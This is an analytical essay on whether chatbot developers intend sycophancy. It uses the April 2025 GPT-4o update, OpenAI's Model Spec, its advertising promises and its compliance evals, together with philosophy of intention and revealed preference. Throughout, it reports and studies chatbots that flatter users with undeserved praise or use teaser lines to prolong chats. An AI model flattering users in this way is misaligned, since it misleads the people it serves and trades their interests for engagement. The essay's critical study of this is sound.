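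These tests would give a clear result for some approval rewards. A team intends flattery if it sets a target for how often the model praises people, writes new training examples when praise falls short, and rejects a fix for undeserved praise because the fix would reduce praise. A team that trains on clicks but penalises flattery, and is content when the flattery disappears and the clicks hold up, doesn't intend flattery, even if it expected some.

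Real cases are likely to be harder, mainly because Bratman's first test is whether someone works out how to bring about a result, and training automates that work. Terror Bomber has to think about how to kill the children. A team that wants flattered users can reward clicks and leave the rest to training. Even a team that wanted flattery could leave no plans for producing it, so the absence of such plans is weaker evidence of innocence than it would be for a pilot.

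The test of ruling out other plans is hard to apply without knowing a team's reasons. A team might reject a penalty on flattery because it wants the flattery to keep users, or because the penalty also removes encouragement that people find useful, and the decision would look the same from outside. The test is also harder to apply to a company than to one person. One person would be irrational to plan both to increase flattery and to introduce a test that would block it, and Bratman takes this pressure towards consistency to be a mark of intention. But a company can easily do both if the department that builds the test has no say in choosing the reward.

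The strongest evidence of intent should be what a team does when flattery fails to appear. Suppose a later update makes the model blunter, fewer people return each day, and the team restores the old version. If the team knew that flattery had been bringing people back, it acted to keep the flattery, as Terror Bomber follows the children. If it saw only that the number of returning users had fallen, it was pursuing return visits, and nobody thought of the means as flattery.

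Keeping track of a result doesn't prove that someone intends it, though failing to keep track suggests that they don't. Bratman points out that a runner might keep an eye on the sneakers for some other reason, such as to measure distance. Similarly, a safety team might measure sycophancy in order to reduce it. On Bratman's reasoning, OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test in April 2025 counts somewhat against an intention to flatter. But a reckless or negligent developer wouldn't test for it either, so the lack of a test may also support a charge of recklessness or negligence.

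Bratman describes a player who aims at two targets in two linked video games, knowing that it is impossible to hit both. Trying for each is sensible, but intending to hit both would be irrational, so the player can try for a target without strictly intending to hit it. Similarly, a company that trains many candidate models and releases whichever brings the most people back needn't have intended any particular candidate to win. Its attitude to flattery could change once it knows which model won, which is a reason to apply the tests to the release separately from the training.

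### What "side effect" excuses

The doctrine of double effect treats the difference between aims and side effects as morally important. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when they may not cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Traditional versions require that the act itself be good or neutral, that the person intend only the good effect, that the harm not be the means to it, and that the good be important enough to justify the harm.

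Calling flattery a side effect is therefore not a complete defence for a company. According to the encyclopedia, the doctrine does not make a harm permissible merely because nobody intended it. The encyclopedia also cites Michael Walzer's argument that people who foresee causing harm must accept some disadvantage to themselves to reduce it. A developer would have to show that the improvement justified the flattery and that it had looked for a less flattering way to achieve it, even if that meant fewer clicks.

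Critics doubt that the line between intending and foreseeing a harm is firm enough for this purpose. One difficulty, which Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, and others call closeness, is that an apparently intended harm may turn out to be a foreseen harm closely tied to a neutral effect that was intended. A developer could say that it aimed only to make people feel appreciated, and that undeserved praise happened to be what made them feel that way. If this redescription works, hardly any company ever intends to flatter.

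Warren Quinn's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is to ask whether someone deliberately involves people in something to further a purpose through their involvement. The harm itself need not be useful. A developer that makes answers more agreeable so that users return seems to meet this test, even if it gains nothing from the false beliefs they pick up. The test doesn't seem to cover a developer that tolerates flattery as a by-product of better coding help. It prevents a developer from conveniently redescribing its aim to leave out the harm, but it also covers much ordinary commerce, since cafés please their customers in the hope that they return. One still has to show that users were harmed.

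Di Nucci raises another objection to the doctrine. The story of the two pilots leaves open whether Strategic Bomber would have bombed the school if it had been the only target, and Bratman concedes that he might have. Similarly, a team that merely accepted flattery might have aimed at it if nothing else had raised retention. The main difference between that team and one that did aim at flattery would then be that the first had better options, which seems a poor reason to judge it more kindly.

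Di Nucci suggests that a plainer principle accounts for much of the moral judgement. If two options serve a legitimate goal equally well and one is far more harmful, a person has a duty not to choose the harmful one. A chatbot company would therefore ask whether a less flattering candidate model did as well on everything that mattered. Test results could show this without anyone having to establish what the staff wanted. The principle is less help when choosing the less flattering model would have meant giving up some benefit, as it probably often would, because that benefit must then be weighed against the harm.

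### How people use "intentionally"

Most people who read a company's denial don't have Bratman's distinctions in mind. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. The other version replaces "harm" with "help". Of those who read about harm, 82 per cent said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about help, 77 per cent said that he had not helped it intentionally.

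Knobe found much the same with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into, or out of, the line of fire. Across the two experiments, participants gave the bad side effects an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the good ones 1.4 for praise. The more praise or blame people assigned, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional. Knobe suggested that the difference between blame and praise might explain why people use the word "intentional" differently for bad and good side effects. *The Knobe Effect*, a later review, lists replications across many cases, cultures and ages.

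Researchers still disagree about why people call the harm intentional. People may mean it literally, because the ordinary idea of intentional action includes a moral element. Or they may say it only because denying it would seem to clear the chairman of blame. In 2021 Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported support for the second explanation. Their participants tended to agree with a statement that the chairman hadn't harmed the environment intentionally but had done so knowingly and deserved blame.

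Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, suspected that people were agreeing with the blame and overlooking the denial. They asked 67 people to rank four statements, which let them condemn the chairman with or without calling the harm intentional. About 52 per cent gave first place to the statement that the harm was intentional and blameworthy, and 21 per cent to the one that blamed the chairman but denied intention. In a further study with 250 people, seeing one statement rather than all four made little difference. These results favour the view that people mean what they say, but the evidence isn't overwhelming, since the average ranks in the first study were fairly close, at 1.90 and 2.34.

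Knobe's chairman is an extreme case, because he hears plainly what will happen and says he doesn't care. A product team seldom gets such a definite warning, and may care a good deal. Knobe's findings are most relevant to a developer that was certain its model would flatter users and didn't care, and they don't extend to one that merely failed to check.

They do give a reason to be wary of one's own judgement. Someone who already thinks a company behaved badly will probably be quicker to call the result intentional, and may then cite that intention as grounds for the blame. A useful check is to imagine that the same team, with the same knowledge, had chosen the same reward, and that it had unexpectedly made the model better at comforting bereaved people. If one wouldn't say the team intended that, then what the team knew is not enough to show that it intended the flattery.

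It seems best to keep "intended" for what a developer aimed at, whether as an end or as a means, and to say outright when it accepted a result, ignored a risk or overlooked one. This matches Bratman's usage and the American code, and it makes it harder for a company to say it didn't intend a result and have people hear that it didn't foresee it. The narrow usage can sound lenient, since a developer that knew exactly what would happen may still not have "intended" it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Bratman quotes, preferred to count as intended every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. His reason was that "we cannot evade responsibility for any foreseen bad consequences" by pleading that we didn't desire them. One can agree with him about responsibility and still use "intended" in the narrower sense.

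## Weighing what the developer said beforehand: missions, specifications and product promises

If a developer intends only what it aims at, its published aims are a natural place to look for its intentions. OpenAI has described its aims in a mission statement, a specification and several posts about its products. These are useful as evidence of what the company wanted only if they are incompatible with some of the things it might do next.

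OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) benefits all of humanity, rules out very little. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced in January that the company would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It describes the company's pursuit of advertising as "always in support of that mission", on the grounds that the money would make AI more accessible. If OpenAI had refused advertising, it could have cited the same mission and argued that people need answers free of commercial influence.

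The general objectives in the Model Spec are nearly as broad. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which came with the first draft in 2024, calls them "broad, general principles". In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) sets out "the intended behavior" of its models and lists three goals: to empower users and developers, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. OpenAI acknowledges that these goals can conflict.

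The document's rules for particular situations are more informative. For example, OpenAI writes that the assistant should act like a conscientious employee who doesn't agree to everything "like a sycophant". When honesty conflicts with warmth, OpenAI wants the model to be polite but not tell white lies that could amount to sycophancy. Anyone can test whether the chatbot follows this rule by showing it a bad poem.

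| Kind of statement | What would contradict it | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Mission, such as benefiting humanity | Hardly anything a company would do | Nobody, in practice |
| Rule for the model, such as not flattering users | Flattering answers | Anyone who uses the chatbot |
| Promise about advertising, such as keeping it out of answers | Answers that change when an advertiser pays | Outsiders, in part, by comparing answers |
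| Promise about training, such as not optimising for revenue | A reward chosen to raise revenue | Staff, or someone with the company's records |

Promises about training bear most directly on intent, and they are also the hardest to check.

### Limits on the model and limits on its developer

In September 2025, OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" to its Model Spec. The section has the document's highest level of authority, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. The assistant must not "adopt, optimize for, or directly pursue" goals beyond those its instructions entail, and the first example listed is revenue or upselling for OpenAI. In one illustration, a user on the free plan who is short of money wonders about upgrading. A good answer compares the plans and points out that the free one may be enough, while a bad one urges the user to pay. The model may still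 recommend a paid plan that clearly suits someone.

In its March 2026 post about the Model Spec, OpenAI gave this section a wider meaning, listing it among commitments that "go beyond directly measurable model behavior" and extend to what the company intends in training. The promise not to optimise for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site" comes from this reading.

The October 2025 wording of the section doesn't mention time. Besides revenue, it lists self-preservation, gathering resources and enforcing laws or morality, and says the list is not exhaustive. OpenAI's release notes record one later update before the March post, in December 2025, and describe it as new principles for teenagers plus "minor edits and clarifications". Either one of those edits added the promise about time, or the March post described the section more generously than the October wording supports. A critic who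 wants to hold the company to the promise should therefore quote the March post, not the October text.

A limit on the model's goals is different from a limit on the developer's training signals. Suppose a developer rewards its model for answers that bring people back the next day, and the model becomes warmer and more admiring. The model may still have no goal related to money. If someone asks about subscriptions, it may honestly recommend the free plan, and so pass a test of "No other objectives", even though the developer shaped its manner for commercial reasons.

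Conversely, a model might break the rule even though its developer had no commercial aim. For example, it might learn a pushy sales style from advertising copy in its pre-training data and urge people to upgrade, although nobody at the company rewarded this. Tests of the model's conduct can't distinguish a developer that keeps commercial aims out of training from one that pursues them skilfully.

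The March wording applies to the developer but leaves considerable room for interpretation. It is a commitment about intentions, so if "intended" means "aimed at", a reward that prolongs conversations as a foreseen side effect wouldn't break it. It concerns how OpenAI optimises answers, which may or may not include choosing between finished models by how many users return. Somebody also has to decide which time is "non-beneficial". OpenAI could reasonably say that an hour spent learning algebra benefits the user, but people who spend an hour being flattered may also say they benefited.

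None of this wording can show what OpenAI wanted in April 2025, because it appeared months after the GPT-4o update. The February 2025 version is a better guide. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says that under this version, models should help users make their own best decisions, avoid steering them with an agenda and give "critical feedback when appropriate". The model called HH plainly fell short of that when it praised the idea of a soggy cereal café.

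### Time spent, return visits and advertising

OpenAI's August 2025 post on what it optimises ChatGPT for is more specific about engagement than the mission or the February specification. But OpenAI says only that it cares "more" about results for users than about time spent, so it may also care about time. In the terms Meta's researchers used for their chat characters, OpenAI gives less weight to the depth of engagement but still values its breadth, since it tracks return visits.

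There are good reasons to treat time spent and return visits differently. A person who gets an answer in two minutes has been served better than one who needs an hour, and OpenAI notes that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Return visits seem a fairer measure, because people tend to go back to tools that help them. OpenAI gives this as its reason for tracking them, writing that returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

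That inference is too strong, because flattery and habit bring people back as well as usefulness. OpenAI had reason to know this. Just over three months earlier, it had withdrawn HH for flattering people, though employees said that HH did well on daily return. In the post, OpenAI refers to the April episode and says it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It doesn't explain how it would distinguish a satisfied user who returns from a dependent one.

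OpenAI has since stated its position on time spent more strongly, then more weakly. Its January 2026 announcement about advertising said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Two months later, the March post ruled out only optimising for time that doesn't benefit the user. None of the three statements rules out optimising for daily return. OpenAI has renounced only one measure of engagement, though a quick reader could think it had renounced engagement altogether.

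OpenAI's promises about the advertisements are firmer. It promised to keep them separate from answers and clearly labelled, never to sell users' data to advertisers, and to keep advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. Its help pages add that advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter" what the model writes. These promises address the risk that a hot-sauce company might pay to have its product included in a recipe. Only the sentence about time spent addresses the risk that OpenAI might favour a chattier model because each further answer is another place for an advertisement.

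How much such a promise conflicts with a company's interests depends on how the company earns money. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models a company that chooses between advertising and subscriptions, where its present choices affect how many users stay. Ad-free answers build up users' experience of the product, which later produces subscribers. Heavy advertising brings in money sooner but weakens that later value. The company does best with ad-free answers when it is patient and each new subscriber is worth a lot. By that reasoning, OpenAI's promise to put trust before revenue is most believable while it expects large future income from subscriptions, and less so if it needs cash quickly. But the company benefits from keeping users in both cases, so even a sincere preference for subscribers gives it no reason to avoid a model that keeps them by flattery.

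Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in 2026, qualifies its warning about engagement much as OpenAI does. It uses "excessive" and "genuine" where OpenAI uses "non-beneficial", and in both cases the developer is the first to judge what the words cover. The passage also describes how Claude should behave, so outsiders can't tell from it, or from OpenAI's rule on upselling, which signals the company may reward. Anthropic is more open about the conflict in one respect, since it acknowledges Claude's commercial importance in the same document.

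A small change to ChatGPT in March 2026 shows how little these texts establish on their own. Nine days before the post on the Model Spec, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut down on "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". Such lines encourage the user to send another message. A model could pick them up from a reward for continued conversation, or from the many web pages written in that style. OpenAI presented the change as an improvement in tone and didn't say where the habit came from. Removing it was consistent with the company's commitment, but whether OpenAI had kept that commitment until then depends on what caused the habit.

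### A target that moves

The Model Spec can run up to three months ahead of the models, so a model that breaks a rule may not have had the relevant training yet. One bad answer is therefore poor evidence of what the company wanted. But a delay in training can't explain why a model moves further from a standard. OpenAI published the February 2025 Model Spec about ten weeks before it released HH, and HH was more sycophantic than the model it replaced, so something in the update made the problem worse.

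A second weakness is that OpenAI can fix a mismatch between the text and the model's behaviour by changing the text. It helps to use the version in force on the day of the decision. OpenAI makes this possible by keeping versions of the document in a public repository, although it said in February 2025 that it would no longer announce every update in a blog post. It also helps to check whether the company changed the text or the behaviour. A developer that loosens its rule against flattery after its model starts to flatter users has accepted the flattery, even if it did not want it at first.

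OpenAI did the opposite. It withdrew HH, and its later changes to the text mostly added protections. The October 2025 version adds a section on users' real-world ties that discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. It also extends the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania. According to OpenAI, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. These revisions are decent evidence that OpenAI doesn't want a flattering chatbot now, but weaker evidence of what it wanted in April 2025, because it made them after seeing the harm and the press coverage.

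Developers may also drop a rule for innocent reasons. The Model Spec used to advise models to show their working before answering hard calculations, and OpenAI says newer models learn to do this without being told. A deleted sentence is worth investigating, but it doesn't necessarily mean the company now wants something different.

### How much these texts are worth

The main argument for trusting a developer's earlier statements is that they make a breach more damaging to the developer. In the discussion under *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, one participant wanted OpenAI to put an informal assurance about the Model Spec in writing because that would make it harder to go back on. Journalists, customers and, in some cases, regulators can quote a published rule against the company that wrote it.

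OpenAI also uses the Model Spec in its own work, and says it trains its models to follow the document's principles. Anyone at the company may propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. If, as List and Pettit argue, a company's intentions depend on how it forms and acts on shared goals, then a text that research, legal and product staff have all agreed on is better evidence of those intentions than one executive's post on X.

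But a company can agree on a text and still not follow it when it is inconvenient. The people who approve the Model Spec may not be the ones who choose a reward or decide on a release. The document evidently had little influence on the decision to release HH.

The Model Spec also leaves out the details of training, which matter most here. OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and omits these details deliberately, because they may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. It also describes the model rather than the whole product, so it largely excludes features such as memory. These are sensible decisions for a document about behaviour, but they mean that readers can't learn from it whether OpenAI rewards the model for thumbs-up clicks.

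A rule against flattery is easy to state when flattery has no commercial benefit, so it deserves more weight once the company has lost something by following it. There is some evidence that this happened to OpenAI after April 2025. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported late that year that OpenAI's efforts to make the model less sycophantic had reduced engagement, and that the company then spent much of the second half of the year looking for ways to raise engagement without making the model sycophantic again. If this is right, OpenAI lost engagement by reducing flattery, which supports its stated intent. But it also cared enough about engagement to try to win it back, which fits poorly with the tone of the August post.

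An earlier rule can also count against the developer that wrote it. OpenAI's specification discouraged sycophancy, which makes it less likely that OpenAI wanted a flattering model as an end in itself, but also makes it much harder to argue that nobody had thought of the possibility. Of the six states of mind a team might have had, the rule makes the worst and the most innocent less plausible. It does little to distinguish among the others, such as accepting some flattery for the sake of other gains, or suspecting a risk and not checking.

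### What compliance tests can show

OpenAI has tried to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses of the document. Models helped write the prompts, and at least one researcher checked each prompt. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short note on what compliance meant in that case. An answer passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

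| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe believe these figures mostly reflect real progress, but they expected some improvement anyway because the document has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such conversations occur. The highest-scoring model was also the grader. The researchers checked the grading notes against answers that people had labelled, which reduces but doesn't remove the risk of a biased grader.

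GPT-4o's score of 72 per cent is nearly useless as evidence about April 2025. It is a single figure for a model that OpenAI updated repeatedly, and the test measured the model against rules, some of which OpenAI wrote later. A low score shows a gap between behaviour and stated intent, which could come from indifference, a lack of skill or a rule that is hard to teach.

The test is also too coarse to measure flattery well. With 596 prompts for 225 clauses, each clause gets fewer than three on average. Suppose a model flatters people in one in ten of the conversations that invite it. It would pass all three of three such prompts about 73 per cent of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73. The prompts are also short and mostly everyday, whereas some of the most worrying reports about ChatGPT involved long exchanges. OpenAI runs separate, more detailed tests for sycophancy, which would be better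 evidence.

No set of prompts can test the promise about training. A grader can see whether an answer pushes a subscription, but not whether somebody chose a reward because it brought people back. But a company that regularly measures how far its models depart from its own rules can't easily claim later that it had no way of noticing them do so. If it releases a version that scores worse on flattery than the last one, its reasons for going ahead will be better evidence of its intent than the rule was.

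## Inferring intent from what was rewarded and released

If a company writes a rule against flattery and then releases a model that flatters users, many people would treat the release as better evidence of what the company wants than the rule. Economists have developed a similar idea, called revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. They and their critics have argued for decades about what it can show, and most of that argument also applies to AI companies.

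### Choices reveal preferences only alongside beliefs

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, the goal was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that person better off. If a shopper who can afford either apples or pears takes the apples, an economist can record a preference for apples without asking about pleasure or any other state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest rule, which is that X is at least as good as Y for someone who chooses X from a set of options that also contains Y. The method works only if choices are consistent, so someone who chooses X over Y one day shouldn't choose Y over X on another.

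OpenAI broke that condition in April 2025, when it replaced GG with HH and decided within three days to go back. The natural explanation is that the company had learned something about HH, not that its preferences had changed. This is also the critics' main point about revealed preference.

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, because what people choose depends on what they believe as well as on what they want. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will probably be wrong about what Sam eats next. Beck also notes that the theory began with models of consumers, which usually assume that people have all the relevant information about their options.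 That assumption is nearly true of someone buying apples, but it poorly describes a team adding a new reward to a training run whose results nobody has seen.

Hausman allowed that a choice can reveal a preference once the chooser's beliefs are known. So an outsider who already knows what a company released will usually learn more from a memo about what staff expected than from further detail about the release. Berneman, in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, thinks a choice can fail to reveal a preference even when the beliefs are known. An investor may want the higher return, believe that a soybean fund will earn it, and still buy another fund by mistake or in a moment of emotion. If we reply that the purchase shows what the investor really believed, Berneman points out, then nobody can establish the belief before seeing the choice. People reason the same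 way about AI companies when they argue that a company can't have taken a warning seriously, because it launched anyway. They have inferred the belief from the launch, so they can't use it as independent evidence of what the launch reveals about the company's wishes.

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen objected that economists expected one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what ought to happen and actual choices. He thought that someone with no use for these distinctions must be "a bit of a fool". Similar distinctions apply to a company's release, which shows what the company chose under pressure from a deadline and close competitors. Its staff may have thought another version was better for users, or even for the business.

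Sen also observed that a set of options can carry information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but leaves when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Going home was possible both times, but the second offer changed what the visitor knew about the host. Similarly, a company that releases the most flattering of five candidate models has shown more about itself than one that releases the least flattering of five, even if the two released models behave identically, though outsiders seldom know what the other four were like.

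Whether a company can have preferences depends on what counts as a preference. Some philosophers regard preferences as states of mind and hold that institutions have none, although their behaviour may look like choice. Functionalism, a looser view, counts anything that ranks options and leads to action as a preference. A company's launch criteria do both fairly literally. Functionalism is also more useful here than the strict economic view, which defines a preference as nothing but a pattern of choices. As Beck explains, a pattern of choices can't cause the choices that make it up, so on the strict view "OpenAI released this version because it wanted people to return" would mean only that OpenAI releases versions that people return to.

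### What a set of weights reveals

Suppose a training reward is a weighted sum of scores for quality and user approval, and the model can give either an honest answer or a flattering one. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total at weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total at weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

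Write *q* for the weight on quality and *a* for the weight on approval. Flattery wins when

0.6*q* + 0.9*a* > 0.8*q* + 0.5*a*,

which simplifies to *a* > *q*/2. Training therefore favours flattery as soon as approval has more than half the weight of quality.

A critic who obtained the second pair of weights could correctly say that a gain of 0.3 in approval makes up for a loss of 0.2 in quality, but couldn't conclude from this that the developer chose to reward flattery. To see that flattery would win, the developer also had to know the four scores. If the team thought users would see through flattery and give it only 0.65 for approval, it would expect the flattering answer to total 0.62 against 0.68 for the honest one, and training to discourage flattery. The same weights are consistent with a team that wanted flattery, a team that expected and accepted it, and a team that misjudged its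 users.

A team can also understand its users correctly but measure quality badly. Suppose the software that scores quality overrates flattery, giving the flattering answer 0.75 when it deserves 0.6. The flattering answer then gets the higher total score once the weight on approval is more than an eighth of the weight on quality. A cautious developer might choose weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for approval, calculate that the honest answer should score 0.74 against 0.66, and still train a model to flatter, because the inflated quality score would raise the flattering answer's total to 0.78.

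Weights are also hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores vary. If every answer gets an approval score between 0.50 and 0.52, differences in approval can change the total by at most 0.008, even with a weight of 0.4. Publishing the weights for GG and HH would help outsiders much less if OpenAI didn't also publish typical scores for different kinds of answer.

It is much easier to infer a developer's preference when the developer chooses the reward weights after seeing the results. Meta's researchers had already measured the gain in Love reactions and the loss of helpfulness when they called a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance. Because we know what they believed about the tradeoff, we can infer from their choice what they were willing to give up. We can infer much less when a developer sets a weight before training and never measures the result.

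### What a launch reveals

A release has a similar problem, though here the missing information is a probability. Suppose a firm launches a new version if the value of the extra retention is greater than the probability of harm times the cost of that harm:

*V* > *p* × *C*.

*C* is the weight the firm itself gives to the harm, so a firm that doesn't care about its users has a low *C*. With invented values of 2 for *V* and 10 for *C*, the firm launches whenever it believes the probability of harm is below 0.2. Outsiders would see the same launch whether the firm thought harm was almost impossible or put its probability just under 0.2.

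They also can't observe *C*. The three firms below all gain 2 from the extra retention, and the numbers are again invented.

| Firm | Cost it gives to harm | Probability it believes | Expected cost | Launches? | Keeps the model once harm is certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned but badly informed | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Concerned but willing to gamble | 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
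| Indifferent | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The launch shows only that *p* × *C* was below 2. That is true of both the indifferent firm, which expects harm but barely minds it, and the badly informed firm, which would mind a lot but doesn't expect any. Once everyone knows about the harm, *p* is 1, so a firm keeps the model only if *V* > *C*. The two concerned firms withdraw it and the indifferent one keeps it, so this later decision can show whether a firm was indifferent or ignorant at launch.

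That inference assumes that a firm loses little besides the extra retention when it withdraws the model. If the older version is so much worse at other tasks that going back would lose the firm a further 9, even a firm that puts the harm at 10 will keep the new model, because withdrawing it would lose 11 (the 9 plus 2 for retention). OpenAI's decision to restore GG rather than something older, partly for its mathematics and coding, may have been an example. Withdrawing a model is also weaker evidence than keeping it, because a firm that puts the harm to users at only 1 will still withdraw the model if it would lose another 5 from bad publicity by keeping it.

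Often we can also examine whether the firm chose to test the model first. The firm that believed there was a 15 per cent chance of harm expects to gain 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 if it launches without testing. If it first runs a test that reliably detects the harm, and launches only if the model passes, it expects to gain 0.85 × 2 = 1.7, so the test is worth 1.2 to it. In general, a reliable test is worth *p* × (*C* − *V*) to a firm that would otherwise have launched.

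Suppose the test costs only 0.1. A firm that gives harm a cost of 10 should skip it only if *p* × 8 is less than 0.1, that is, if it believes the probability of harm is below 1.25 per cent. The launch alone was consistent with any belief up to 20 per cent. If the firm launched without a cheap test, either it was very confident that there would be no harm, it didn't much mind the harm, or nobody thought of testing. These states of mind are still quite different, but there are fewer possibilities, and one can look for evidence of each. If staff had warned of the problem, for example, it is hard to believe that nobody thought of testing.

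The calculation depends on the test being cheap and reliable. OpenAI was still developing its sycophancy test in April 2025, so it would have had to delay the update as well as pay for the test. Anthropic had built one in 2022, which suggests that OpenAI could have had one in time. But different people from those who approved the update probably made the earlier decision about which tests to build.

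### Selecting a version is also optimisation

Optimising means searching through options for the one that scores highest on some measure. Training does this in very many small steps. A company does it in one large step when it tests five finished versions on users and releases the one that brings most people back. The company has then optimised for retention, even if retention was not part of the reward.

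How much this changes the model depends on the number of candidates and how strongly flattery correlates with retention. Suppose there are five candidates whose ability to retain users follows a bell curve. The best of the five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between flattery and retention is 0.5, an invented figure, the winner will on average be 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate, which few people would notice. But if engineers build each new batch around the last winner, and the new candidates vary as much as the old ones did, then after six rounds the released model will be about 3.5 standard deviations more flattering than the original average. Only about one in 4,000 candidates from the first batch would have been as flattering.

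In actual releases, A/B tests have random error, the correlation could be much weaker, and a team that notices the trend can train against it. Still, the arithmetic shows that flattery can accumulate without anyone choosing it. Similarly, a dairy farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk will change the animals' bodies in many ways that nobody on the farm has measured.

Screening the candidates first doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the screen may not measure the relevant quality. OpenAI's tests of intelligence and safety did not measure sycophancy, so the candidates that passed could still differ in how much they flattered people, and the A/B test could favour the ones that flattered most.

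A company that selects models by how often users return wants flattery as a means to that end only if someone there has connected flattery with return visits. This is why the testers' unease about HH matters so much. If a second model with the same fault won, the flattery would be harder to explain as unintended, because by then the company would know what its test tended to select.

### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

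Some people would skip this inference and judge a company by its results. They often quote the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, which comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines, living things and organisations).

Beer meant something milder than the slogan suggests. Harish (2022), in *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID*, gives his fuller wording, that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions". In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), Beer described waiting for a car repair while the manufacturer moved spare parts slowly from one garage to another. The company may have seen this as a system for tying up as little money as possible in parts, but Beer saw a system for not supplying them. He conceded that such examples may be absurd, but thought they showed that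 the purpose comes from the observer. If so, two observers can assign different purposes to the same system without either having discovered what its managers wanted. nelhage (2025), an engineer, similarly reads the slogan as advice on where to start when trying to understand a system.

Dash's *Systems* (2024), the popular version, goes further and recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are precisely what it was designed to produce. This assumption has some merit as a way of getting people to look at incentives. But if it were treated as a conclusion about ChatGPT, the fact that HH flattered people would prove that OpenAI designed it to, and no company could ever truthfully say that a behaviour was unintended.

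Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in April 2025 on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A cancer hospital tries to cure as many patients as it can, but cures only about two thirds of them because cancer is hard to cure. The maxim confuses this failure with not trying. New York's buses emit billions of pounds of carbon dioxide as a side effect of carrying people, and the maxim confuses that side effect with their purpose. Alexander also searched X for the phrase and found that people who applied it to a particular system mostly picked the worst thing the system did and declared that to be its real purpose.

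Many readers objected, and Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. Some had defended Beer's more careful statement that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do. Alexander answered that Iran's intelligence service constantly fails to keep Israeli agents out of the nuclear programme, but anyone predicting what it will do next should assume that it is trying to. A good test of a claim about purpose is whether it helps predict behaviour. Alexander also applied this test to the hospital, whose managers would welcome a cheap way to cure more patients and would dismiss anyone who proposed a way to bring the cure rate back down to 66 per cent.

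Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes*, defends the maxim as an often useful heuristic. In a comment that Alexander reprinted, Reddy suggests that it suits organisations whose own incentives produce the bad result, but not those, like hospitals and armies, struggling with something difficult. A civil service, for example, may say it wants rapid change but reward caution. Alexander thought it clearer to say that the civil service's goal is change and its incentives prevent it.

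Reddy's distinction is useful for chatbots even if one agrees with Alexander about the word "purpose". A hospital doesn't pay its doctors more when patients die, but a developer that rewards approval in effect rewards flattery whenever flattery is popular. Flattery is therefore more like the civil service's caution than like a hospital's failure to cure an incurable cancer. Some of the failure may still be due to difficulty, since it is hard to make a chatbot warm without making it flattering.

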